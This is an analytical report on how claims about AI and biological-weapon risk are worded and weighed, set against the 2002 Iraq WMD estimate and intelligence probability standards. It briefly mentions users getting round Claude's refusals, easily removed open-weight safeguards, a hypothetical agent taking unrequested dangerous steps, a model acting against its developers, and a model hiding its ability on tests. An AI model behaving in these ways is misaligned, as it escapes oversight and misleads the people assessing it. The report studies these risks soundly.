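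"Cannot rule out" means that a test failed to exclude something. It gives no probability, which also depends on how good the test is and what people had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 percent of models that could really help an attacker would do well on a certain virology test, but so would 60 percent of models that could not. A new model does well. If testers had thought there was a 10 percent chance that it was dangerous, their estimate should now be 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.54), or about 15 percent. If they had started at 50 percent, it should now be about 61 percent. Intelligence analysts would call the first "very unlikely" and the second "likely", but both sets of testers could truthfully write that they cannot rule out the danger.

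A weak test makes it easier to say that a company "cannot rule out" a risk, because a weak test can exclude less. A company that had run no tests could truthfully say the same. Readers who take the phrase as a sign of alarming evidence are sometimes mistaken, because it may reflect how little anyone has measured.

OpenAI wrote that it would treat ChatGPT agent as High although "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. This sounds like reassurance, while Anthropic's report that it lacked proof of safety sounds like a warning, but both statements are compatible with the same odds. Because OpenAI said only that it lacked "definitive" evidence, it could have had strong evidence that fell short of proof, or hardly any.

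People have read the rating in different ways. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) presented it as a warning in the headline, although the article has "might raise". *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for giving the rating "even without definitive evidence of risk". Boaz Barak of OpenAI was clearer than the card. According to Fortune (2025), he acknowledged that the company "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, and added that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His first statement describes the evidence and his second explains a decision. Separating them makes it harder to mistake the decision for an estimate.

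A cybersecurity case shows that "cannot rule out" can be a temporary finding. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. By early September, according to its *Path to Astra*, the company was preparing to release a model it placed at that level. The definition of that level lists things a tester can watch a model do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Nobody can lawfully run the equivalent test for a biological weapon from start to finish, so the doubt may last much longer in biology.

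Not ruling out a capability can also set a precedent for later models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warned that the company's coming models "face an increasing risk of meeting this threshold". Thirteen months later, in the June 2026 card, Anthropic said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 has CB-1 capabilities, but treated the model as having them. One reason it gave was that Mythos 5 performs strongly compared with earlier models for which it had not ruled out CB-1, so it would classify Mythos 5 the same way by default unless it saw compelling evidence to the contrary.

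This is a sound rule for safeguards, because if a weaker model might be dangerous, a stronger one might be too. It adds no evidence on the question left open in May 2025, though the June card has other evidence on it, including experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic also says in the card that once it has safeguards in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. That is a sensible use of staff time, but it gives the company less reason to find out how dangerous its models are at the point when legislators have more interest in knowing.

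### "Low, but higher than for any previous model"

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has filters that block dangerous biology, while Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In the executive summary of the June card, Anthropic judges that the model does not cross CB-2, but adds that the version without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

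These claims are consistent because CB-2 requires the model to replace a world-leading specialist. That definition comes about fifteen pages after the summary, so a reader who stops at the summary could easily think the claims conflict. In the body of the card, Anthropic says the model is too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors to replace most such experts, but can "likely accelerate" well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success. The company also thinks that replacing an expert "may now be possible in a few areas".

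Anthropic also publishes its evidence, some of which points against its conclusion. It names a plant biology exercise as its strongest sign of CB-2 capability. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that work of this kind would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

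Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled the specialists' advantage. The result is only weak support for that, because with six pairs, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five by chance alone. No pair worked without the model, so nobody measured how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been. The figure for working days is the graders' guess. An intelligence analyst would be expected to state these limits alongside the finding.

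On the other side, Anthropic lists the model's weak ideas, its poor strategic judgment and the company's own inability to test whether the model's biological designs would work. It also discounts impressive scores because AI systems tend to do worse in real settings than on well-defined tests. The company says that it knows this effect best from software engineering but believes it holds for biology. This is a linchpin assumption, and Anthropic states it and its basis openly, which few others in the debate do. But the company doesn't say what would follow if the assumption were wrong. Since it places Mythos 5 "near the border" of the threshold, a reader may suspect that the verdict would change.

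The claim about catastrophe depends on a different assumption. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. It does "not currently assess" that such states are prioritizing this. Its belief that the risk is "low" therefore rests partly on a judgment about the intentions of foreign governments, the sort of matter that Sherman Kent thought might be unknowable even to a spy service. The card gives no source for that judgment.

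The summary and the discussion of biological risk give no probability range for "low". Anthropic evidently treats such words as grades, because on 25 June, sixteen days after publication, it corrected the summary's rating of a different risk, that the model would act against its developers' wishes, from "low" to "very low". Without ranges, readers can't tell how far apart the two grades are.

Anthropic uses "risk" in two senses when writing about this model. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, it wrote that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors". In the card, it described the catastrophic risk as low. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in any year there is a 1 percent chance that a capable group tries to make a novel weapon, and that the model raises the group's chance of success from 5 to 15 percent. Most people would call that threefold uplift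 substantial. The yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, which many people would call low. An advocate could therefore quote the first statement accurately, and a sceptic the second.

Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a better model for such statements. It breaks its case about misaligned models into numbered claims with probability words. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic's staff have not noticed "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each graded "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker arguments can add up to a stronger one if they are independent, and listing them separately lets a critic ask whether they are independent.

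### From "treat as" to "meet"

OpenAI's successive statements about biology show how a judgment can appear to change without explanation. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to "treat" ChatGPT agent as High, citing the lack of definitive evidence. Within weeks it used almost the same sentence for GPT-5. In July 2026 it was "treating" the three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. In November it "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "meet" the threshold.

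Treating a model as dangerous is a decision, while determining that it meets a definition is a finding of fact. The definition here is that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. If its wording is taken literally, OpenAI went in sixteen months from lacking definitive evidence of this to asserting it. That assertion would be among the most important AI-bio claims any company has made.

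The test results do not obviously explain the change in wording. SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found "mixed changes relative to earlier models" rather than a step change. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that scores on the tests for High had slipped slightly. OpenAI may have concluded, from evidence gathered over the year, that earlier models had already met the threshold. Or the change may be one of drafting, because the sentence in the November card uses one verb for both biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had firmer grounds for saying that a model meets the cybersecurity threshold. The second explanation seems at least as likely. ICD 203 would have required a statement of whether the judgment was new and what information it was based on.

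Mowshowitz did better on the harder question of whether the models reach OpenAI's Critical level in biology. He wrote "I doubt that the models deserve the Critical designation here" and added that he was "not so confident that they don't". The wording is informal, with no number and with likelihood and confidence combined in one sentence, but a reader can tell which way he leans and how firmly.

### Officials, advocates and sceptics

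McCallum names terrorists and says what they might gain, so his warning is more specific than most. He uses the word "could", to which the American standards assign no probability. His earlier remark that this had not yet happened separates what is known from what he fears.

The Commission on Biodefense states as fact that AI "can already design novel biological threats," but only part of that claim is established. Hindustan Times reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill *E. coli* bacteria. Those viruses do not attack people, so the claim that AI can design new threats to humans is an inference. The word "design" obscures that inference because it can mean either a file on a computer or something that someone has shown to work. Anthropic, by contrast, said it could not check whether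 its own model's designs would work.

Lentzos was talking about organisations that already have laboratories and trained scientists, so she doubts that AI can substitute for skill, but she isn't sceptical about the danger as a whole. Her view is close to Anthropic's on Mythos 5, and an uplift trial with beginners could test it. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, is the most direct about what is unknown. He told Hindustan Times that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance "or which actor will try to exploit them first".

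Claims about past events need the same care. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". According to Digi24, there were five cases, one of which involved researchers planning experiments on how a bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so "could support" would be true of them as well. Anthropic also said that some of the users had found ways round the restrictions after the system first refused them, which bears on intent. But that behaviour fits a frustrated scientist as well as a weapon-maker, and the announcement's phrase doesn't indicate which is more likely.

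### What the laboratories already do well

These companies show the public more of their evidence than most intelligence agencies ever have. Anthropic sets many of its benchmarks before it reports the scores. On a test of virology questions with images, the benchmark is the experts' average of 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On one of two longer virology tasks, the model scored 0.77, below the benchmark of 0.80 and slightly worse than two earlier models. Anthropic published that score and attributed it to shorter answers that skipped steps worth points. Because the score is public, outsiders can accept that explanation or argue that missing a benchmark should still matter.

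OpenAI's November card is similarly open about its methods. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card on a test in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without help. The company added, "We do not yet have an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift", so readers have no basis for treating the score as either alarming or comforting. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether a version of Astra without safeguards would come up with dangerous new ideas. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This wording limits the verdict to their own tests, and the card discloses that only two experts were involved.

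Turner also describes a test that asks the model to estimate the probability that an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results from seven academics, and OpenAI's staff can compare the model's probabilities with what happened. They could check their own judgments about the model's dangers in the same way if they attached probabilities to them.

Outside checks vary more. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in a *System Card* (2026) in September, and the LessWrong reviewers found no sign that the company had asked third parties to assess chemical and biological risks before release. They agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objected that the verdict depends heavily on the subjective grading of perhaps fewer than ten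 experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability, because human participants got more resources than the model did. Intelligence analysts would weigh those points when setting a confidence level, and would probably choose "moderate" at best.

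## Which errors of the Iraq estimate could recur in AI-bio claims?

The mistakes behind the 2002 estimate were mostly errors of reasoning, which people can make without secret intelligence. Five of them could recur in claims about AI and biological weapons. There is good evidence that people have already repeated some of the five, and weak evidence for the others.

### Demanding proof of innocence

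The presumption that Iraq had weapons predated the estimate. In 1999, US agencies told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programs since the 1998 air strikes, but that "given its past behavior, this type of activity must be regarded as likely" (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's study *WMD in Iraq*). Nuclear analysts later told the Silberman-Robb commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

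US policy also required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, and analysts applied the same rule when judging whether it had. A government can reasonably refuse to trust a country that has cheated before, but that country may have disarmed without proving it.

Anthropic similarly applies strict safeguards unless its staff can clear a model. This is a sensible rule for action when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost a company $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth buying whenever the chance of danger is above 1 percent. A company that put the chance at 3 percent should install them and also tell anyone who asks that the model is almost certainly not dangerous.

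The case for caution is stronger when a developer cannot correct a mistake. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The team found them about as capable as the leading models, with safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. A company can add safeguards later to a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

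The error would be to treat safeguards as evidence of danger. Anthropic came closest to this when it classified Mythos 5 by default, partly because the model was stronger than earlier ones it had not cleared. The Iraq estimate also inherited doubtful judgments from earlier papers, but Anthropic, unlike the intelligence agencies, told its readers that the classification was a default. Still, a legislator who saw only a list of models under strict safeguards could take unanswered questions about those models as proof that they were dangerous.

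### One test and many warnings

Analysts mistook a hundred reports from one source, Curveball, for growing confirmation. The AI result most likely to cause the same error comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about why laboratory experiments with viruses fail. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it with academic partners in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94 percent of the virologists who took the test, even though the virologists answered questions in their own specialties.

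The result spread quickly. That week AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors", although the test had compared models with experts, and only on written questions. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards lists the result as *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), even though it involved no direct harm. In May, Justen (2025) reported in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists, a figure that came from the text-only questions of the same test.

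The result then became part of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already had, so a reader could easily conclude that the risk had risen fivefold.

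Reaching the milestone early does not show that the risk rose fivefold. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the milestone as hypothetical, and most of the experts thought the future they were imagining was years away. The milestone came early either because the danger had arrived early or because the test was easier for AI than they had expected. A later survey favours the second explanation. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters at least four months after the o3 result. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk was again 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the panels differed and the later survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some forecasters may also have given low estimates because they trusted companies'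 safeguards. Still, the estimates give no sign of a fivefold rise.

AI developers also rely on the VCT, which is one of the three public tests that appear most often in their assessments of biological risk, according to the research institute Epoch AI. They do not all use the same version. AI Frontiers describes a test with 322 questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the total as 279, uses only the 107 that need no images, and warns readers not to take the result as a score on the whole test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses 101 text-only questions. It found that a coding model did no better than other open models on the VCT and a related test about dangerous pathogens, but was roughly on par with the human experts. If an unremarkable coding model can match virologists on these questions, a match is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds.

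Each score adds information about a model but doesn't help establish whether a high score makes an attack more likely, because the questions are nearly the same each time. SecureBio also made the pathogen test, helped check o3 against the team of virologists, and tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Much of the public evidence therefore depends on one organisation's view of which skills matter. This differs from the Curveball case because other researchers can run SecureBio's test themselves, while the CIA could not question Curveball until a year after the invasion.

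### A caveat on its way to the headline

OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 shows where a caveat can disappear. The company admitted its doubt in the system card, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI repeated it in public. Fortune quoted him, but its headline left out the doubt: *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025). The opening sentence of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* left it out too.

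| Where the wording appeared | Wording | What happened to the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | "treat" as High; no "definitive evidence" | Stated |
| Barak's public defence | "can't say for sure" | Stated |
| Semafor, first sentence | "might raise the risk of bioterror" | Reduced to "might" |
| Semafor, headline | "raises bioterror risk" | Gone |
| Fortune, summary | researchers "found" it "could also potentially help novices" | Kept, but presented as a finding |
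| Fortune, headline | "has the ability to aid" | Gone |
| IBTimes UK, first sentence | "officially classified" as "a high bio-risk tool" | Gone |
| NTI, analysis | "a risk that Agent could meaningfully help novices"; "precautionary approach" | Kept |

In 2002 the CIA removed much of the intelligence agencies' doubt from its public paper on Iraq. In 2025 OpenAI published its doubts, but the press left them out, mainly in headlines, where space is short. Readers could check the headlines against the system card, but the public had no access to the classified estimate.

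OpenAI still made the mistake easy, because most people who see "High" next to "biological" will think of high risk, as IBTimes UK did, rather than a level of ability. Even NTI, which mentioned the precaution, wrote that OpenAI was "classifying" the model as High, although the company had only decided to treat it that way. I chose this one example because the wording changed so clearly, so it can't show how often caveats disappear.

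### Ability and intention

The Iraq Survey Group (2004) found that Iraq had kept, and in some cases improved, research capabilities that it could easily have used for biological weapons. The group found no sign that Iraq had done so after 1991. Before the war, analysts had inferred an active weapons program from signs of such capabilities.

The AI Frontiers phrase "capable threat actors" involves a similar leap, because a threat actor is someone who wants to do harm, and a virology test doesn't measure intent. This is probably just loose wording. No company statement discussed in this report uses a model's ability to help attackers as evidence that people will attack. Guerra lists "technical, operational, and motivational barriers" along the whole path to an attack, and considers it an open question whether AI could motivate someone to cause harm.

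A case in India described by Digi24 could lead people to make the reverse error. In 2025, police there investigated an alleged bioterrorism plot in which a doctor and others reportedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about producing ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. If the allegations are true, the case is evidence of intention but provides little evidence about uplift.

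The distinction is harder to apply to AI agents, which can act without step-by-step instructions. Homeland Security News Wire argues that an agent with broad research goals and weak oversight might take dangerous steps that nobody requested. No such case is publicly known, but if one occurred, knowing what the agent's users wanted would not be enough to judge the risk.

### Explaining away a weak result

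When UN inspectors failed to find Iraq's suspected mobile factories, the CIA argued that this showed how well Iraq had hidden them. People who test AI models face a similar temptation when a model does badly, because they can always suppose that it would have scored higher with better elicitation (methods for drawing out its abilities).

The best example is a trial from the summer of 2025. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, one of its researchers recalls that after o3's result on the VCT it "remained unclear" how much AI would help novices in practice. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, therefore gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks similar to those needed to rebuild a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models. About four people (5.2 percent)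 in the AI group finished all three main tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect, but that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Some people thought the trial confirmed that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill people learn only by doing. Others thought the models had been too weak to help. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. It focuses on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which required analysis on a computer and no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step, the original study counted 56 as having chosen the right materials. But many of them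 had requested several sets and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had chosen materials and a method that could work, and 12 completed the task. The success rate at the manual step was 21 percent on the original count, but could be as high as 41 percent on the new one.

The new figure may be too high, because the 29 people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and that a new trial could find more uplift.

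The researchers' explanation can be tested, although it could look like another case of experts explaining away an unwelcome result, especially since some of them work at SecureBio. If newer models give good advice and novices still do no better, bad advice was not the main obstacle. Anthropic's claim that short answers caused a low virology score is also testable, because its staff can ask the model for longer ones. The CIA's argument about hidden trucks, by contrast, allowed no result that would count against it. No published warning seems to attribute a weak biology score to a model deliberately hiding its ability. Such a claim would be the closest parallel to Iraq, because a high score and a low score would both count as signs of danger.

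Parry and colleagues checked whether forecasters changed their minds. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the AI group to finish all three tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median forecast was 40 percent. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

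Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or trained scientists can reasonably leave their estimate unchanged, because the trial did not study them. But anyone who would have become more worried after the opposite result should lower their estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3 percent and sees one chance in five that a trial will find a large effect, which would raise the estimate to 0.7 percent. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to 0.2 percent if the trial finds no such effect, because 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.3. Otherwise the forecaster expects, before seeing any evidence, that the trial will on average raise the estimate. Parry and colleagues also asked people how hypothetical future results would change their estimates, which makes this inconsistency easier to spot.

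Skeptics can explain away evidence too. Some took the trial as proof of the tacit knowledge barrier, although the result also fitted another explanation. According to the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 people who failed the task after choosing materials had used the wrong materials or method, so their problems started before manual skill mattered. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" can refer to any know-how an experiment requires. A skeptic who uses the term that broadly can blame any novice's failure on missing tacit knowledge and dismiss any success by saying the task didn't require it.

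### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

Inspectors with enough access could eventually have found out whether Iraq had biological weapons in 2002. Claims about what a model can do are easier to check, because a developer can repeat a test, change the questions or let outsiders test the model. Developers therefore have less excuse than the intelligence agencies did for leaving such questions unanswered.

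Other AI-bio claims concern attacks that nobody may attempt. Guerra told RAND that it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on what she calls snapshots of particular steps. Even perfect tests of today's models would not show who will try to misuse future ones.

Old evidence also misled analysts about Iraq. Most of what they knew about its weapons dated from before 1991, and they overestimated what was left. Old evidence about AI can instead understate the risk, because models improve and a reassuring trial from 2025 becomes less reassuring each year. After seeing the results of Active Site's trial, the forecasters expected 7 percent of an AI group to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts may be right, but the experts in the earlier survey expected AI to progress on the VCT years later than it did.

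### The danger of saying too little

The agencies' confidence in 2002 was partly a reaction to an earlier mistake. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal program. They discovered their error after the Gulf War, and the discovery shaped their judgments for years, according to the Silberman-Robb commission. People who fear repeating the Iraq failure could overcorrect and write only that AI "could" help terrorists. The commission accepted that "when the evidence is equivocal, the conclusion must be as well", but it also warned that too many qualifications can make the analysis equivocal.

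A government that waited for firm evidence before building defences against AI-enabled bioweapons might start too late, because these defences take time to set up. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants governments to build several layers of defence before the ability to make such weapons is "undeniably advanced". She recommends controls on access to dangerous information, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly to an attack and trace its source. Her argument does not require claiming that AI has already made an attack likely.

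Experts underestimated AI's performance on the VCT and then overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory, so neither alarm nor reassurance is a safe default.

A writer can give a low probability and still make a strong case for action. A 0.3 percent yearly risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means an average of at least 300 deaths a year, and a 1.5 percent risk means at least 1,500. The experts in the first survey thought the yearly risk would be 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that screening DNA orders and preventing users from bypassing models' safeguards would reduce it to 0.4 percent. A legislator can ask the experts to defend those estimates and weigh them against the cost of the safeguards, which is impossible with a warning that AI "could" help terrorists.

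## What would an AI-bio claim look like if it followed the standards?

Legislators hear many claims like this invented one: "AI is putting biological weapons within reach of terrorists." This claim does not specify which terrorists it covers, when the weapons will be within reach, how much harm they would do, or how much closer AI has brought them.

Real forecasts can be a little more precise and still be hard to use. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, says his group expects a moment of alarm over AI and biology, and that there could "potentially" be either another disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face hack or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He gives a time limit, which most people do not. But "potentially" fits any odds, and the forecast combines a kind of event that has already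 happened with a catastrophe that has not, so a second hack on that scale would make it come true even without a bioweapon incident.

A writer can make the invented sentence meet the American standards without describing any pathogen or method. The writer mainly has to decide exactly what to claim.

### Fixing the terms

| Element | Original sentence | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Weapons "within reach" | Someone deliberately starts an epidemic |
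| Actor | "Terrorists" | An individual or small group with almost no laboratory experience |
| Harm | Not stated | More than 100,000 deaths |
| Time | Not stated | The calendar year 2028 |
| Comparison | Not stated | The same people with the internet but no AI model |

These choices follow the available evidence. The participants in the main laboratory trial had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and forecasters have estimated the risk of epidemics of this size for 2028. A writer who chose a different year or kind of attacker would have to guess how far the evidence applied.

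The definition leaves out trained scientists, governments, accidents and smaller attacks. Any of these may matter more than the case it covers, and each needs its own claim, because evidence about beginners is of little use for judging what a professional virologist could do.

The original sentence also combines two questions that need separate judgments: whether AI helps untrained people do laboratory work, and whether anyone will use that help to start an epidemic.

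### The laboratory evidence

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Active Site's 2025 trial. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 with only the internet completed the three core tasks. The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate with only the internet, but there were only nine successes, and the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

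The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent with the internet and 40 percent with AI. Because the actual rates were much lower, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore can't prove that AI gives no uplift.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability of at least some benefit. Results on most of the individual tasks favored the AI group. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group. The combined analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned it in advance, although other versions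 of the model gave broadly similar answers.

The same trial can therefore be summarized in quite different ways. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Active Site wrote in its public summary that the results "suggest a positive trend". Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only one will probably get the wrong impression.

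The trial may understate the danger because participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker could take longer and work with others. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But the trial may also overstate the danger, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and used models without their safety filters. The METR researcher who helped run the trial acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

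The evidence is also ageing, since four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. The closest is a small study in *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection, in which novices wrote plans for rebuilding a virus with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Unlike the trial, the study compared two AI models, which can show whether releasing the new one adds to the existing danger but not how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

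Computer-based tests suggest much larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. This is consistent with the trial, because AI may help more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. But the trial may understate what newer models can do, since these models avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's transcripts.

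### The forecasts

Experts have to estimate the chance of an epidemic, because there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median estimate for a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 27 of the 46 experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records gave similar answers.

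The forecasters disagreed far more than the medians show. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of them gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. After the trial, the median fell to 0.2 percent and the range narrowed considerably. But the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group rather than the evidence.

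These forecasts also cover more than the rewritten claim does. Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as attacks, whoever caused them. Epidemics that untrained people start on purpose are only part of that total, so their probability must be lower. A GovAI report starts from a yearly risk of 0.15 percent for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and a GovAI summary of the same work gives the figure as 0.1 percent.

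### Five likely steps

Many warnings describe each part of the danger as likely, so 0.3 percent may seem low. Layering accounts for some of the difference. Suppose a disaster requires a group to decide to attack, get useful help from an AI model despite its safeguards, complete the laboratory work, avoid detection, and cause a large epidemic. Suppose also that an analyst judges each of these five steps "likely", or 55 to 80 percent, given the earlier ones.

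If each of the five steps has a 55 percent chance, the bottom of the "likely" band, the chance of all five is 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. At the top of the band, 80 percent, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An analyst who calls each step "likely" has therefore described an outcome that is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" overall. For this kind of attack, the first step is surely much less than likely in any given year, which lowers the total much further.

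Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also make a danger look too small. Suppose half of all groups are competent and always succeed at two steps, while the other half always fail at both. Each step has a 50 percent success rate, so multiplying gives 25 percent, but the true figure is 50 percent because the same groups pass both steps. The number of groups also matters. If ten groups each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 40 percent.

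Splitting the danger into steps also shows where AI could matter most. If AI raises the success rate of the laboratory step from 20 to 28 percent and changes nothing else, the chain becomes 1.4 times as likely. If attackers already succeed at a step 80 percent of the time, even perfect help with that step cannot make the chain more than 1.25 times as likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore advises against spending experts' time on steps with a very high success rate before AI.

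### Odds too small for a word

A yearly risk of 0.3 percent falls below the lowest band on the ODNI scale, but over ten years the same risk adds up to about 3 percent, which does have a term on the scale. The chance of getting through one year without such an epidemic is 99.7 percent, so the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 97 percent. The same calculation for a yearly risk of 1.5 percent gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one epidemic in ten years.

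| Risk in one year | Term | In 1,000 such years | Risk over ten years | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | None | 2 epidemics | 2% | Almost no chance |
| 0.3% | None | 3 epidemics | 3% | Almost no chance |
| 0.7% | None | 7 epidemics | 7% | Very unlikely |
| 1.5% | Almost no chance | 15 epidemics | 14% | Very unlikely |

The ten-year figures assume a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful because both the models and the safeguards keep changing. They still show how poorly the verbal terms convey this risk. A legislator who heard the yearly risk described as "almost no chance" would not know that it had just risen fivefold.

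The simplest remedy is to give a numerical range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, each expert gives a best guess and an interval around it. The experts first do calibration exercises, and skilled forecasters then question their reasoning. Unlike the phrase "almost no chance", a range shows how unsure the experts are.

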